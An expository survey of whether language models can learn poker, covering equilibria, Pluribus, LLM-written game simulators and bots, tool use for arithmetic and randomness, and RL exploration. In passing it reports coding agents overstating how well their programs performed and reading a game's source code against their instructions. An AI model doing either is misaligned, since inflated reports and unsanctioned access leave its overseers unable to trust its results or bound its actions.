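Every finite game has an equilibrium, and the winnings at a six-player poker table add up to zero if the house takes no fee. A commenter who had built commercial poker programs, aelaguiz, was therefore mistaken when he wrote that three or more players can't reach an equilibrium because the game is no longer zero-sum. However, nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium with more than two players, and a player who found one might not benefit from it.

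Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show why equilibrium strategies can fail with more than two players. Each player picks a place on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, as are 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If each player computes a different one of these equilibria and takes its first position, they end up side by side at 12, 1 and 2. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

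Pluribus's success at six-player poker is therefore an experimental result that no theorem guarantees. Pluribus also doesn't adapt to its opponents. A reader, nabla9, suggested a harder test with two professionals and three weak players at the table, where the professionals might take the weak players' money while Pluribus fell behind. The published matches didn't test this, because they involved only professionals and copies of Pluribus.

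### How much of the objection is about text

Clark's complaint about arithmetic is the one most specific to language models, which write sums out as text. But DeepStack doesn't leave its arithmetic to a neural network either. Ordinary code tracks the pot, updates the range and runs CFR, while the network only estimates values. A fair comparison would give the language model similar help. A program could also help the model keep track of the game by storing its notes on ranges in a fixed form instead of a growing transcript.

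The need for precise bet sizes looks overstated. Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 sizes at each decision, and DeepStack considers two or three plus an all-in bet, yet both beat professionals. Precise ranges and frequencies are harder to do without.

The other arguments apply to any neural network. No model will see more than a tiny fraction of the 10^160 situations in training, whether it learns from text or from cards. AlphaZero had the same problem in Go and overcame it by generalising and searching. michalsustr said that any approximation of a strategy would have the consistency problem that DeepStack had to solve. Clark's proposed model would have it too, unless the exploring program around it also keeps its decisions consistent.

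The record therefore gives more support to Clark's exploring program than to Clark's choice of network, a BERT trained on hand histories. Neither Pluribus nor DeepStack resembles such a model. Facebook trained Pluribus without graphics processors, and Pluribus's rough strategy is a stored set of probabilities. DeepStack's network takes ranges, the pot and the shared cards as input, but not the sequence of bets.

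Exploration is largely a question of efficiency. CFR tries the alternatives systematically, and Pluribus saved time by skipping actions with very negative regret in 95% of rounds. A language model learning from its own attempts tries only what it is reasonably likely to write. Judging whether training can overcome that limit also requires evidence from outside poker.

In tests by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting took 636 hours and $1,915 to play 5,000 hands of poker, or nearly eight minutes and 38 cents a hand. The computing for Pluribus's whole training run cost about $144. At GPT-5.4's price per hand, 100 million hands of practice would cost $38 million. With GPT-5.4 Nano, the cheapest model in the tests, they would cost about $65,000. These are retail prices for playing, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of training, and a model that already knows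 something about poker might need far less practice. The cost is a strong reason not to use a large reasoning model to generate hundreds of millions of hands, but it doesn't show that a language model can't learn the game.

Michalsustr also questioned the point of training a language model on a solver's output, since anyone who has that output could use a much simpler method, such as looking up the most similar solved hands. Bluecalm replied that a language model might compress the patterns more efficiently, which is possible but needs testing.

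### Rebuilding the player and explaining its moves

The obvious reply to Clark is that someone has to rebuild a purpose-built player for each new game. The work this takes depends on what can be reused. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reusing a learning algorithm and reusing trained weights. AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. But DeepMind had to encode each game's board and moves, and it trained a separate network for each game, so the network trained on chess could not play Go.

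Poker methods are harder to move to other games. Michalsustr noted in October 2025 that hold'em ranges stay manageable because players receive no more private cards after the start. In games where players keep drawing cards, the number of possible hidden hands grows exponentially, and no search method had yet worked well for them. Within poker, GTO Wizard AI handles different stack sizes, tournament formats and numbers of players with one general program.

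A general language model can attempt a new game from a description of the rules. This is an advantage for someone who wants one system for many tasks, but it doesn't help determine which kind of model would play poker better.

People can learn from purpose-built players, though critics also say these players can't explain their decisions. Li and colleagues describe earlier no-limit poker programs as difficult to understand and reproduce, but the programs do show how often to take each action with every hand. Facebook reports that Pluribus's play supported the usual advice against merely calling the big blind, except for the player who has already posted the small blind. Its play contradicted the advice against "donk betting", which means opening the betting in a round after ending the previous one with a call.

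They don't give a reason in words that a beginner could apply to the next hand. A language model can easily write one, but it may be wrong even about the cards, as Claude Opus 4.6's was in the earlier example.

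## The case for letting the language model call or write the specialised program

Strong poker programs already exist, so a language model could use one. In SweetSoftPillow's thread, a reader called btilly predicted that general models would improve at particular games mainly by learning when to call a specialised engine, but pointed out that then "you're basically playing that game engine". Another reader, eru, thought it would be more interesting if the model made its own tools. Someone could describe an invented variant of chess or poker, and the model would write rough code to help it play, then deal with errors as they arose.

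On this view, the language model doesn't need to hold the skill in its weights. Clark would get a specialised player, and Tostino would get one from a language model with a code environment.

### Four degrees of help

How much credit the model deserves depends on what the outside program does. For each system in their survey, Luo and colleagues ask what the game or workflow supplies and what the AI has to do itself. The answer can vary a lot even for a single decision, such as the earlier bluffing decision with 100 chips in the pot, a bet of 100, twelve strong hands and fifteen weak ones.

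The model has already worked out its range and chosen the right calculation when it calls a calculator to divide 6 by 15.

A simulator applies the rules and outputs the result. The model could use it to play thousands of hands, bluffing with 40% of the weak hands and then with 60%. At 40%, the average winnings would be about 67 chips whether the opponent always calls or always folds. At 60%, they would be about 56 chips if the opponent always calls and 78 if the opponent always folds. The model still has to decide which opponent to simulate and what to conclude.

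A solver returns the answer itself, which is to bet a weak hand 40% of the time. The model only has to describe the situation correctly and follow the advice, as in ToolPoker, a system by Dai and colleagues that consults a solver. If the model misreads its cards, it gets a correct solution to a different hand. (The expert-written rules that Li and colleagues supplied fall between a calculator and a solver, since they narrow the choice of moves without computing an equilibrium.)

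Finally, the model can do all its work before the first deal by writing a program that plays the whole game. The program may contain a calculator, a simulator and a solver.

Btilly's objection holds when the model calls a solver. Any two models that describe a hand correctly and follow the same solver will play equally well, so we learn almost nothing about either model from their results. A solver is enough for someone who only wants to win at hold'em, but it doesn't help settle whether a language model can learn the game. The objection is much weaker when the model writes the program, unless it has copied a published one, so games with no published engine are a better test.

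### Writing the rules and leaving the moves to search

The idea of one program that can play any game is older than language models. *Learning to Play* describes general game playing, in which a program works out how to play a game from rules written in a formal language. Such programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. But someone first has to translate each game's rules into the formal language.

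In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a Python program that lists a game's legal moves, applies a move and works out the result. The model received the rules in ordinary English and records of five games played with random moves. Other software turned those records into tests and returned any errors to the model for another attempt. Tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

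In nine of ten games, this player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the ten games, so the model could not have copied an engine for those. In the five games without hidden information, the player also did about as well as the same search running on the correct code.

For games with hidden information, the model also had to write a function that guesses what the player can't see. The tests check that each guess is possible given what the player has seen, but not how likely it is. In poker, the function could guess only hands the opponent could hold and still get their probabilities wrong, and getting those right is most of the difficulty. The method handled Leduc hold'em after four or five calls to the model, though its results in play varied a lot. It failed to learn gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls,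 the program still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong.

A program can also pass every test and be wrong. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass all its tests and agree with the real game on at least 98% of the positions its search visited, but it scored only 40% against the same search with the correct rules. An equal player would have scored about 50%.

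The reason is simple probability. If a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, then N random games all miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

When the rule comes up in 2.5% of games (r), there is an 88% chance that it appears in none of five games and an 8% chance that it appears in none of 100. If it comes up once in 1,000 games, the chance that it appears in none of 100 is 90%. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the loss in score from lacking the rule, here about nine percentage points, to get the expected harm. A poker simulator could lack the rule for side pots for the same reason, since side pots matter only when players go all in for different amounts.

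Giving the model more examples didn't fix the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models correctly coded the rules in the description but didn't infer the missing rule from recorded games. Testing on competent play worked better. In a hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty guessing function passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing just one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

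### Language models as authors of poker bots

*Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, tests language models by having them write complete poker-playing bots in Python. Each bot's main function receives the state of the hand and returns an action. Other functions run at the start and end of each hand, so the bot can keep records on its opponents. The model gets five rounds to improve its code using feedback, and then the bots play no-limit hold'em six at a time. According to the project's code repository, *huskyholdem bench*, a game lasts 1,000 hands, each bot runs in its own sandbox, and the score is the money won.

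Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came first on average over several trials. The better models tended to write balanced or aggressive bots, while the weaker ones wrote more defensive bots. The bots played only against one another, so the tournament can rank the models but can't show how far the best bot is from a professional or from GTO Wizard AI. An aggressive bot may also have done well just because the others folded too often.

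*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) also included poker among its six programming contests. Two models at a time edited their programs over 15 rounds and could read the logs of earlier rounds. GPT-5 was clearly the best at poker, with an Elo rating of 1599. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was first overall, had 1248, so GPT-5 would be expected to win about 88% of their poker tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4, the winner at Husky Hold'em, came fifth of eight. The ranking evidently depends a good deal on the opponents and on how the models can revise their code.

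The models were poor at checking their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about one in five. Most of the models usually made edits unsupported by the logs or their own tests. In one contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost every round to a program written by a human expert. *ProxyWar* (2026), which also had models write programs to play board and card games, reports a gap between code that passes tests and code that performs well in competition.

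### What coding agents could build by 2026

Those results no longer reflect what models can do. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, September 2026) reports on coding agents that started with a description of a game, a raw interface to it and an empty file. They had no stated time limit and could play the game as often as they liked while writing the program. The finished program then had to play unseen levels or maps without help from a model.

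The three games were an unpublished roguelike (a dungeon game whose levels vary between attempts), StarCraft II (a real-time war game) and a free version of Civilization (a much slower game of conquest). The table gives the share of games that the finished programs won or cleared.

| Game and difficulty | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished roguelike | 39% | 85% | 98% |
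| StarCraft II, "Elite" opponent | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest opponent, which cheats | – | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one opponent at normal difficulty | – | 5% | 100% |

This is the best reply to btilly. The agents had the same interface and no engine to call, yet their average scores on the roguelike ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference must come mostly from the models, although Huang and Xiao can't rule out some effect from the different agent software each company supplies. Practice also helped, since models that wrote the program in one go, without playing, averaged at most 27%, and access to the game added 10 to 78 points.

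This approach was also cheap. An average GPT-6 Astra session on the roguelike cost $14.85, less than GPT-5.4 cost for 40 hands of poker in the tests by Provost and colleagues. The finished program can then play for any length of time without model fees.

The computer opponents in StarCraft II and Civilization are fixed, however, so a program can win by exploiting the same weakness every time. Nobody tested the finished programs by training a counter-strategy against them, which is the most important test in poker. To pass it, an agent would probably have to write a solver based on counterfactual regret minimisation or something similar. That looks feasible for small poker games, since textbooks explain the algorithm. Huang and Xiao cite a 2026 paper by Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan in which coding agents built a self-play system like AlphaZero's for Connect Four that performed comparably to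 an existing solver.

The agents were still weak at checking their programs. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agent chose to end, its last round of tests used only levels it had already tried. In 18 of 21 cases, the agents' final claims overstated how well their programs performed. In one Civilization session, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about 190 hours, made 50,000 tool calls and left a program that won none of its 16 games.

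Huang and Xiao then tested whether better checks would help. They paused sessions by Claude Fable 5 and continued each in two copies, one with the old test levels and one with new ones. The copy with new levels produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 points. The same change made no clear difference for Claude Opus 5, which was already near the maximum score, or for Claude Sonnet 5, which did not run the tests at all in some sessions.

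### Training a model to build players

If the model's job is to write a program that plays poker, an episode should be a whole programming session instead of a single hand. The actions are writing, running and testing code, and the grader plays the finished program against opponents that the model hasn't seen.

One advantage of having the model write a program is a much less noisy score. The program can play 10,000 hands without any calls to the model, and averaging over that many hands instead of one reduces the effect of luck by a factor of 100. The drawback is that the model receives only one score for an hour or more of work, which makes it hard to tell which edit helped. Smaller rewards along the way can partly make up for this.

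Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, used rewards of this kind to teach a model with 3 billion weights to write game simulators. The model first imitated correct programs and then practised with GRPO. Its code went through four sets of checks:

1. The code compiles and contains every required function.
2. It survives 100 random games without crashing or contradicting itself.
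3. It reproduces about five short scenarios that a stronger model wrote from the rules, with partial credit for getting some of them right.
4. In games with hidden information, the histories it reconstructs fit what the player saw.

Imitation mainly improved the programs' syntax, and RL made them follow the rules more closely. Games with hidden information remained difficult. The checks rely on random games and a few scenarios, so they could easily miss a rule like Aguilar Martín's tie-break. A safer reward would include games by a strong player and give the most weight to how well the finished program plays.

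Yang and colleagues suggest training on contests between programs because the opponents keep improving, whereas a model can learn nothing more from a set of unit tests once its code passes them. For poker, the grader should also include a program trained to exploit the model's bot. The grader and the test hands need to be protected from the model, too. In 30 of Huang and Xiao's 292 roguelike trials, the agent read the game's source code although its instructions discouraged this. It gained no measurable advantage there, but RL would reinforce the habit wherever it increased the reward.

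### Tasks with no simulator or no time

A model can write a useful simulator only if it can express in code how the world will respond. The bargaining game in Lehrach and colleagues' tests worked because players chose from a fixed list of 121 actions. In a real negotiation people can say anything, and no fixed rules determine how others will respond. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with free-form text to future work. Poker has a milder version of this problem, since a simulator can deal the cards correctly and still be wrong about how a particular opponent plays.

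Time limits rule out this approach only when the model has no time to write the program before the game. A program written in advance can play StarCraft II in real time, which a slow reasoning model could not. But GPT-6 Astra took between half an hour and just over an hour to write its roguelike players, and Claude Fable 5 took up to seven and a half hours. If an unfamiliar game starts at once, the model has to rely on its weights and whatever tools it already has. Slow games are also harder to prepare for. A full game of Civilization takes minutes to hours, and the typical GPT-5.6 Sol session ended without testing the final program on a complete new game.

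Hold'em has short, exact rules and leaves plenty of time to prepare, so the most likely obstacle is that the organiser doesn't allow code, as at PokerBattle.ai.

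## Whether tools fix errors in arithmetic, randomness and reading the game

Clark's complaint that language models are inaccurate covers four different kinds of error. Suppose a player should bluff with a certain poker hand 40% of the time. A model could get that figure wrong through bad arithmetic, which is the only one of the four errors a calculator prevents. It could have the right figure and still bluff almost every time, because it can't draw at random. It could misread its cards, then do the arithmetic and the random draw correctly for the wrong hand. Or it could conclude that it should randomise, have a random number generator available, and pick an option without using it.

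### Exact arithmetic

Clark supported the complaint about arithmetic by citing a University of Chicago paper, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes training a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. After training on 80,800 problems with answers, the transformer got fewer than 1% of new products right. A network with six times as many layers did no better.

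The middle digits cause the trouble. Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero. Column k of the long multiplication has the total

t_k = (sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1).

The last digit of the column total t_k goes into the answer and the rest carries over to the next column, so the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products. The network learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle.

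The same small network learned to multiply when the researchers changed the training. In one version, the examples at first included written working, and the researchers removed some of it each round until only the problem and the answer remained. That network got every test product right. In another version, they kept the original examples but also trained the network to predict t_k at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. So the network was capable of multiplication, but ordinary training hadn't found the solution.

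Bai and colleagues tested networks of two to twelve layers that were trained only on multiplication and had to answer without showing any working. These experiments don't support the broad claim that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at multiplication, which appears in the University of Chicago's summary for the public, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* Bai and colleagues also cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

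A reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line. Laying out the digit products on a two-dimensional grid means that each step needs only nearby entries, and a network with 321 weights is enough to do the multiplication. This supports Clark's view, because it shows how much an input designed for the task can help.

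Large models get around the problem by writing out their steps. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues tested eight large models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use tools. The table shows how often GPT-5 was exactly right.

| Task | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning | Tokens per problem at maximal reasoning |
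|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 |

(The researchers couldn't check whether GPT-5 secretly used a calculator, so they treat these scores as upper bounds.)

Poker needs far less precision. Kreitner and colleagues also gave partial credit for correct leading digits. Judging by those scores, GPT-5's wrong products at minimal reasoning were still right to about three significant digits on average, which is normally enough for pot odds. A calculator gives the exact answer using a few tokens instead of thousands.

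Kreitner and colleagues nevertheless call tools a crutch, because the model has to stop, write out the calculation correctly and wait for the result. They propose giving each number a single token made from its binary form, and report that small models trained this way learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. This could help a model that has to take in thousands of numbers at once, but poker rarely requires that.

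The size of the multiplication problems that models can solve without tools has changed over time. Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo reported that OpenAI's o1 struggled beyond nine digits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models solved more than half of the problems at lengths up to eight digits, but every model failed at 15 digits.

"Bad at math" is no longer true of language models in general. *Close Enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that they have resolved some Erdős conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also notes that they remain unreliable at bare arithmetic, and that commercial systems often pass larger sums to a tool. The paper's own measurements cover only small models, the best of which got 61% of nearly 17,000 multiplications right. The accurate version of Clark's complaint is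 therefore that language models make mistakes in long sums when they have no tools or room for working.

### Drawing at random

Language models used to fail at even the simplest random choice. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Meta's Llama-3 answered "heads" in all 660 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. (Temperature is a setting that makes less likely tokens more or less common in the output.)

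Newer models are still poor at random sampling without help. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 probability distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one response, the best passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed on none. One distribution required an answer of 1 with probability 0.7, and about seven of the models were off by roughly 0.3, which is the error a model makes by answering 1 every time. A poker model that did this would always bet in situations where it should bet 70% of the time.

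In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who has to guess succeeds 75% of the time against a guard who follows this instruction. Against the models, an attacker who always picked the server the model guarded least often would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

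The software that generates the output picks each token using the model's own probabilities, which may not match the ones in the instruction. Gu and colleagues found that training after pretraining seems to make the mismatch worse. When they asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit with its reasoning switched off, it gave one digit a probability of 66%. The pretrained-only version gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Changing the temperature did not fix the problem.

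Showing a model its earlier choices helps with the frequencies but makes it switch options too often. When Foster did this with a series of 50–50 choices, five of the six models chose each option about half the time, but they did so by switching in 80–99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent could often guess such a model's next move from its last one. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each option, while a fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of the 48.

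An outside random-number generator almost entirely solves the randomness problem. In Foster's test with a random-number tool, the remaining errors were 1–3 points, about what perfect play would show over so few draws. Gu and colleagues also found that leading models can reliably turn a supplied random number into a draw from a simple distribution. A poker environment could therefore include a new random number in every prompt, so the model wouldn't need to call a tool.

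*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a model which has to call a generator has only memorised the vocabulary of probability. This may be fair about what models understand, but it doesn't matter in poker, where an opponent sees only the bets. The paper also reports that the strings of "random" characters models write themselves are also biased, which is a reason to require a real generator.

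### Keeping track of the state

A calculator can't detect whether the model has entered the right cards. Suppose the shared cards are two fours, a nine, a jack and a two, with no flush or straight possible. A model holding an ace and a four has three of a kind, and only 18 of the 990 hands the opponent could hold would beat it. If the model misreads its cards and enters a king and a queen, the calculator will show that 597 hands beat it. That count is correct for the cards entered, but a model that relies on it will probably fold one of the best hands it could have. Models have misread their cards in this way in real tests.

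The environment can prevent this by passing the cards directly to the counting program, so the model doesn't have to transcribe them.

Keeping accurate track of the state matters more in longer sequences. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
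|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

A model that wrote out all 990 hands and judged each with 99.9% accuracy would finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. Code that loops through the hands doesn't have this problem. Checking also helps. If a check catches nine in ten mistakes, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

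Real errors aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide. In poker, a mistake in one hand also doesn't directly affect the next, as long as the environment deals and displays each hand afresh. Errors build up mainly within a hand, as the model revises its estimate of the opponent's range.

Suppose the true odds that the opponent is bluffing are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. In each of four betting rounds, the model multiplies its odds by how much more likely a weak hand was than a strong one to bet that way. If it overstates that ratio by 20% each time, its final odds are too high by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, and it estimates a 41% chance of a bluff. For a player who beats only bluffs, calling a half-pot bet breaks even at 25% but looks very profitable at 41%. A program can store the opponent's range and multiply perfectly, but someone still has to supply the ratios, which depend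 on how this opponent plays. The environment doesn't provide that information.

### Acting on a conclusion

Foster's main experiment used a game in which the tempting choice differs from the equilibrium choice. One player chooses top or bottom while the other chooses left or right. Each cell of the table gives the first player's prize, then the second's, as multiples of a base prize.

| | Left | Right |
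|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the first player chooses top. The second player earns p + 2(1 − p) from left and 2p + (1 − p) from right, and these are equal when p = 1/2. The first player's big prize, k, doesn't appear in this equation, so however large k is, the first player should choose top only half the time. If the first player chose top more often, the second player would earn more by going right.

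When k was 8 and no random generator was available, all six models chose top in at least 95% of their replies. People chose top at a similar rate, 96%, in the experiment that Foster copied. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies from the games with larger prizes, and in every one the model worked out the equilibrium correctly before settling on a single option, so ignorance of the theory doesn't explain the models' choices.

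A random generator helped only the models that used it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions when k was 2, but in 7% when k was 4 or 8, where randomising mattered more because one option looked better. Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a number almost every time and came within about two percentage points of equilibrium. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used the generator in 94% of decisions at the higher prizes, but often with the wrong probabilities when it played the second role. Even with the generator available, an opponent who had studied a sample of a model's choices could earn 4–14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

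*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that even strong models stop randomising against weaker opponents, which is a mistake only if the opponent notices.

Having the model state its probabilities and letting ordinary code make the draw, as suggested earlier, would help the models that skipped the random number generator. It would help Nemotron less, because its probabilities were often wrong.

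### Training models to use their tools

When the model can choose whether to use a tool, training can teach it to use the tool more often and more effectively. Lin and Xu's proof, described earlier, shows that tools let a model find some answers it could otherwise only guess, but only experiments can show whether it learns to find them.

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks, trained on 107 and kept 37 for testing. Their largest model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, first imitated 6,500 correct solutions by GPT-4o that mixed reasoning with code. It then practised with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), making five attempts at each problem with up to eight pieces of code per attempt. A correct answer earned 1 point, with small adjustments for format and length. Accuracy on the 37 test tasks rose from 44.1%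 to 72.4%, slightly above the 70.9% GPT-4o scored with its own code interpreter. The model also began writing code to check its answers, a habit that can slow the build-up of errors.

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Across three sizes of model, RL at first added only 3.4 points on average. The number of different tasks seems to have been the problem, since RL added up to 27.4 points when the researchers trained on one task and only 3.3 when they trained on all 107. Part of the reason is that many of the tasks were too hard. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes G attempts, the average squared difference between an attempt's score and the group's mean is

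p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G).

With five attempts, this is 0.2 when the model succeeds half the time but only 0.016 when it succeeds 2% of the time, so very hard problems contribute little to the update. Chen and colleagues therefore started with the problems that had the most room for improvement and added the others in stages, which raised the gain from RL to 9.3 points. The single-task result is encouraging for Tostino, who wanted a model that specialises in one game. However, a poker score is much noisier than a check on whether an answer is correct.

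A model that never opens the calculator can't learn from its score that the calculator is useful. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* by changing both the model's actions and its training. Normally a model calls a tool by writing text in a fixed format, which other software interprets. Yue and colleagues instead gave the model extra actions outside its vocabulary. One of these opens the calculator, and the model can then only press calculator buttons until it presses "=".

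During training, the software also goes back to a point in an attempt where the word "calculate" would have been likely, makes the model open the calculator there, and lets it continue. If all the ordinary attempts fail, the update rewards the altered attempt by the amount it outscored the original. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this method beat models that called tools through text by 26.3%. A typical problem is to make −4212 from 2900, 1205, 5911 and 4, and one solution is 2900 − 5911 − 1205 + 4.

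With the same method, a model learned to sort four items perfectly without seeing their values. It could only compare two items or swap two, so it had to use the results of earlier comparisons. It found an efficient procedure without being shown one. This is direct evidence that training can improve a model's ability to keep track of state, though four items have only 24 possible orders.

Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, trained on much longer tasks. They used a language model to split solutions to programming problems into small functions, which became tools. In one example, the player must find the number closest to 8 in the sorted list 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, but can look up only one position at a time. The collection has 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks. Only a correct final answer is rewarded.

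An average CodeGym task takes 44 steps, so a model with 99% accuracy per step would finish one without a mistake about 64% of the time. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that required at least ten tool calls and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved in at most one of four attempts. Training on these tasks raised that model's score on τ-Bench, a separate test of customer-service tasks, by 8.7 percentage points. Models that reason at length sometimes skipped the tools once they had all the information, so the researchers gave them versions of the tasks that were harder to solve by reasoning alone.

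In poker, ordinary code can do the arithmetic, make the random draws and record the visible cards and bets. Training can make a model better at deciding when to use code, and if the environment makes every draw, the model has fewer chances to ignore its own conclusion. The model can still make errors when it estimates hidden cards from an opponent's betting. In the sorting and CodeGym tasks, a tool call returned true information about what the model couldn't see. No tool does this for a poker player's hidden information, and opponents choose their bets partly to mislead.

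## Whether reinforcement learning finds strategies the model did not already have

Clark also complained that language models lose focus while exploring. This objection is harder to answer than the one about accuracy. A calculator can correct a model's arithmetic, but RL only strengthens things the model already does sometimes, because a strategy it never tries in training is never scored.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the training program compares G attempts. They all fail with probability

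(1 − p)^G.

Take a bluff that a player has to keep up over three rounds of betting, and a model that bets only one time in ten in each round. It completes the bluff with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. The chance that none of 16 attempts contains the whole bluff is 0.999^16, or 98.4%. If the environment gives 1 point for success and nothing for failure, all 16 scores are then equal, so the group teaches nothing. (In poker the scores would still differ, because the other choices differ, but they would contain no information about the missing bluff.)

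The table shows how often a whole group fails.

| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 1% | 85.1% | 52.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 35.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 90.3% |

Each training step uses many groups of outputs, which makes a rare success more likely to appear. With DeepSeek's batches of 8,192 outputs, a success rate of one in 1,000 gives about eight successes per step, while a rate of one in a million gives about one every 120 steps. So RL can learn from rare successes, but it soon becomes impractical as they get rarer.

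### Models that stop trying new options

In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured exploration using a multi-armed bandit, a task that requires little else. The model is given 5, 10 or 20 buttons, each with its own average reward, and presses one at a time for 50 steps. Because the rewards are noisy, it has to divide its presses between the best button so far and buttons it has tried less. The main tests used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights.

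A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives each button a score equal to its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. A common version is

average + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button. Suppose that after 20 presses one button has averaged 0.6 over ten presses and another has averaged 0.4 over two. Their scores are about 1.4 and 2.1, so the rule picks the second. It tries every button once before it repeats any.

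The language models were much greedier. They settled on the best button they had tried, and after about ten steps they rarely tried a new one. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the larger two tried 65%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. That last figure overstates the problem, because 50 steps are too few for 20 buttons, and the larger models lost less reward than the upper confidence bound rule did over so short a game.

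The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if that action earned low rewards. In a test of this, it chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model.

The largest model often failed to act on what it knew. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the upper confidence bound rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It calculated the right button 87% of the time but pressed that button in only about a fifth of its decisions. In 58% of its decisions, it calculated correctly but then pressed the best button it had already tried. Foster's models similarly worked out the right mixture and then settled on one option.

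RL reduced all of these problems without removing them. The smallest model explored less at first, but after 30,000 updates it tried 12 percentage points more of the ten buttons. The model's rate of copying actions that had appeared only a few times in the record dropped from 70% to 35%. It still copied actions that had appeared many times.

Simple additions to the training helped more. Giving the models an extra point for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons they tried from about 50% to 70%. Making them try every button at the start also improved their results a lot, which suggests that they choose fairly well once they have information about each button. Imitating 32,000 games played by the upper confidence bound rule brought the smallest model close to the rule's performance.

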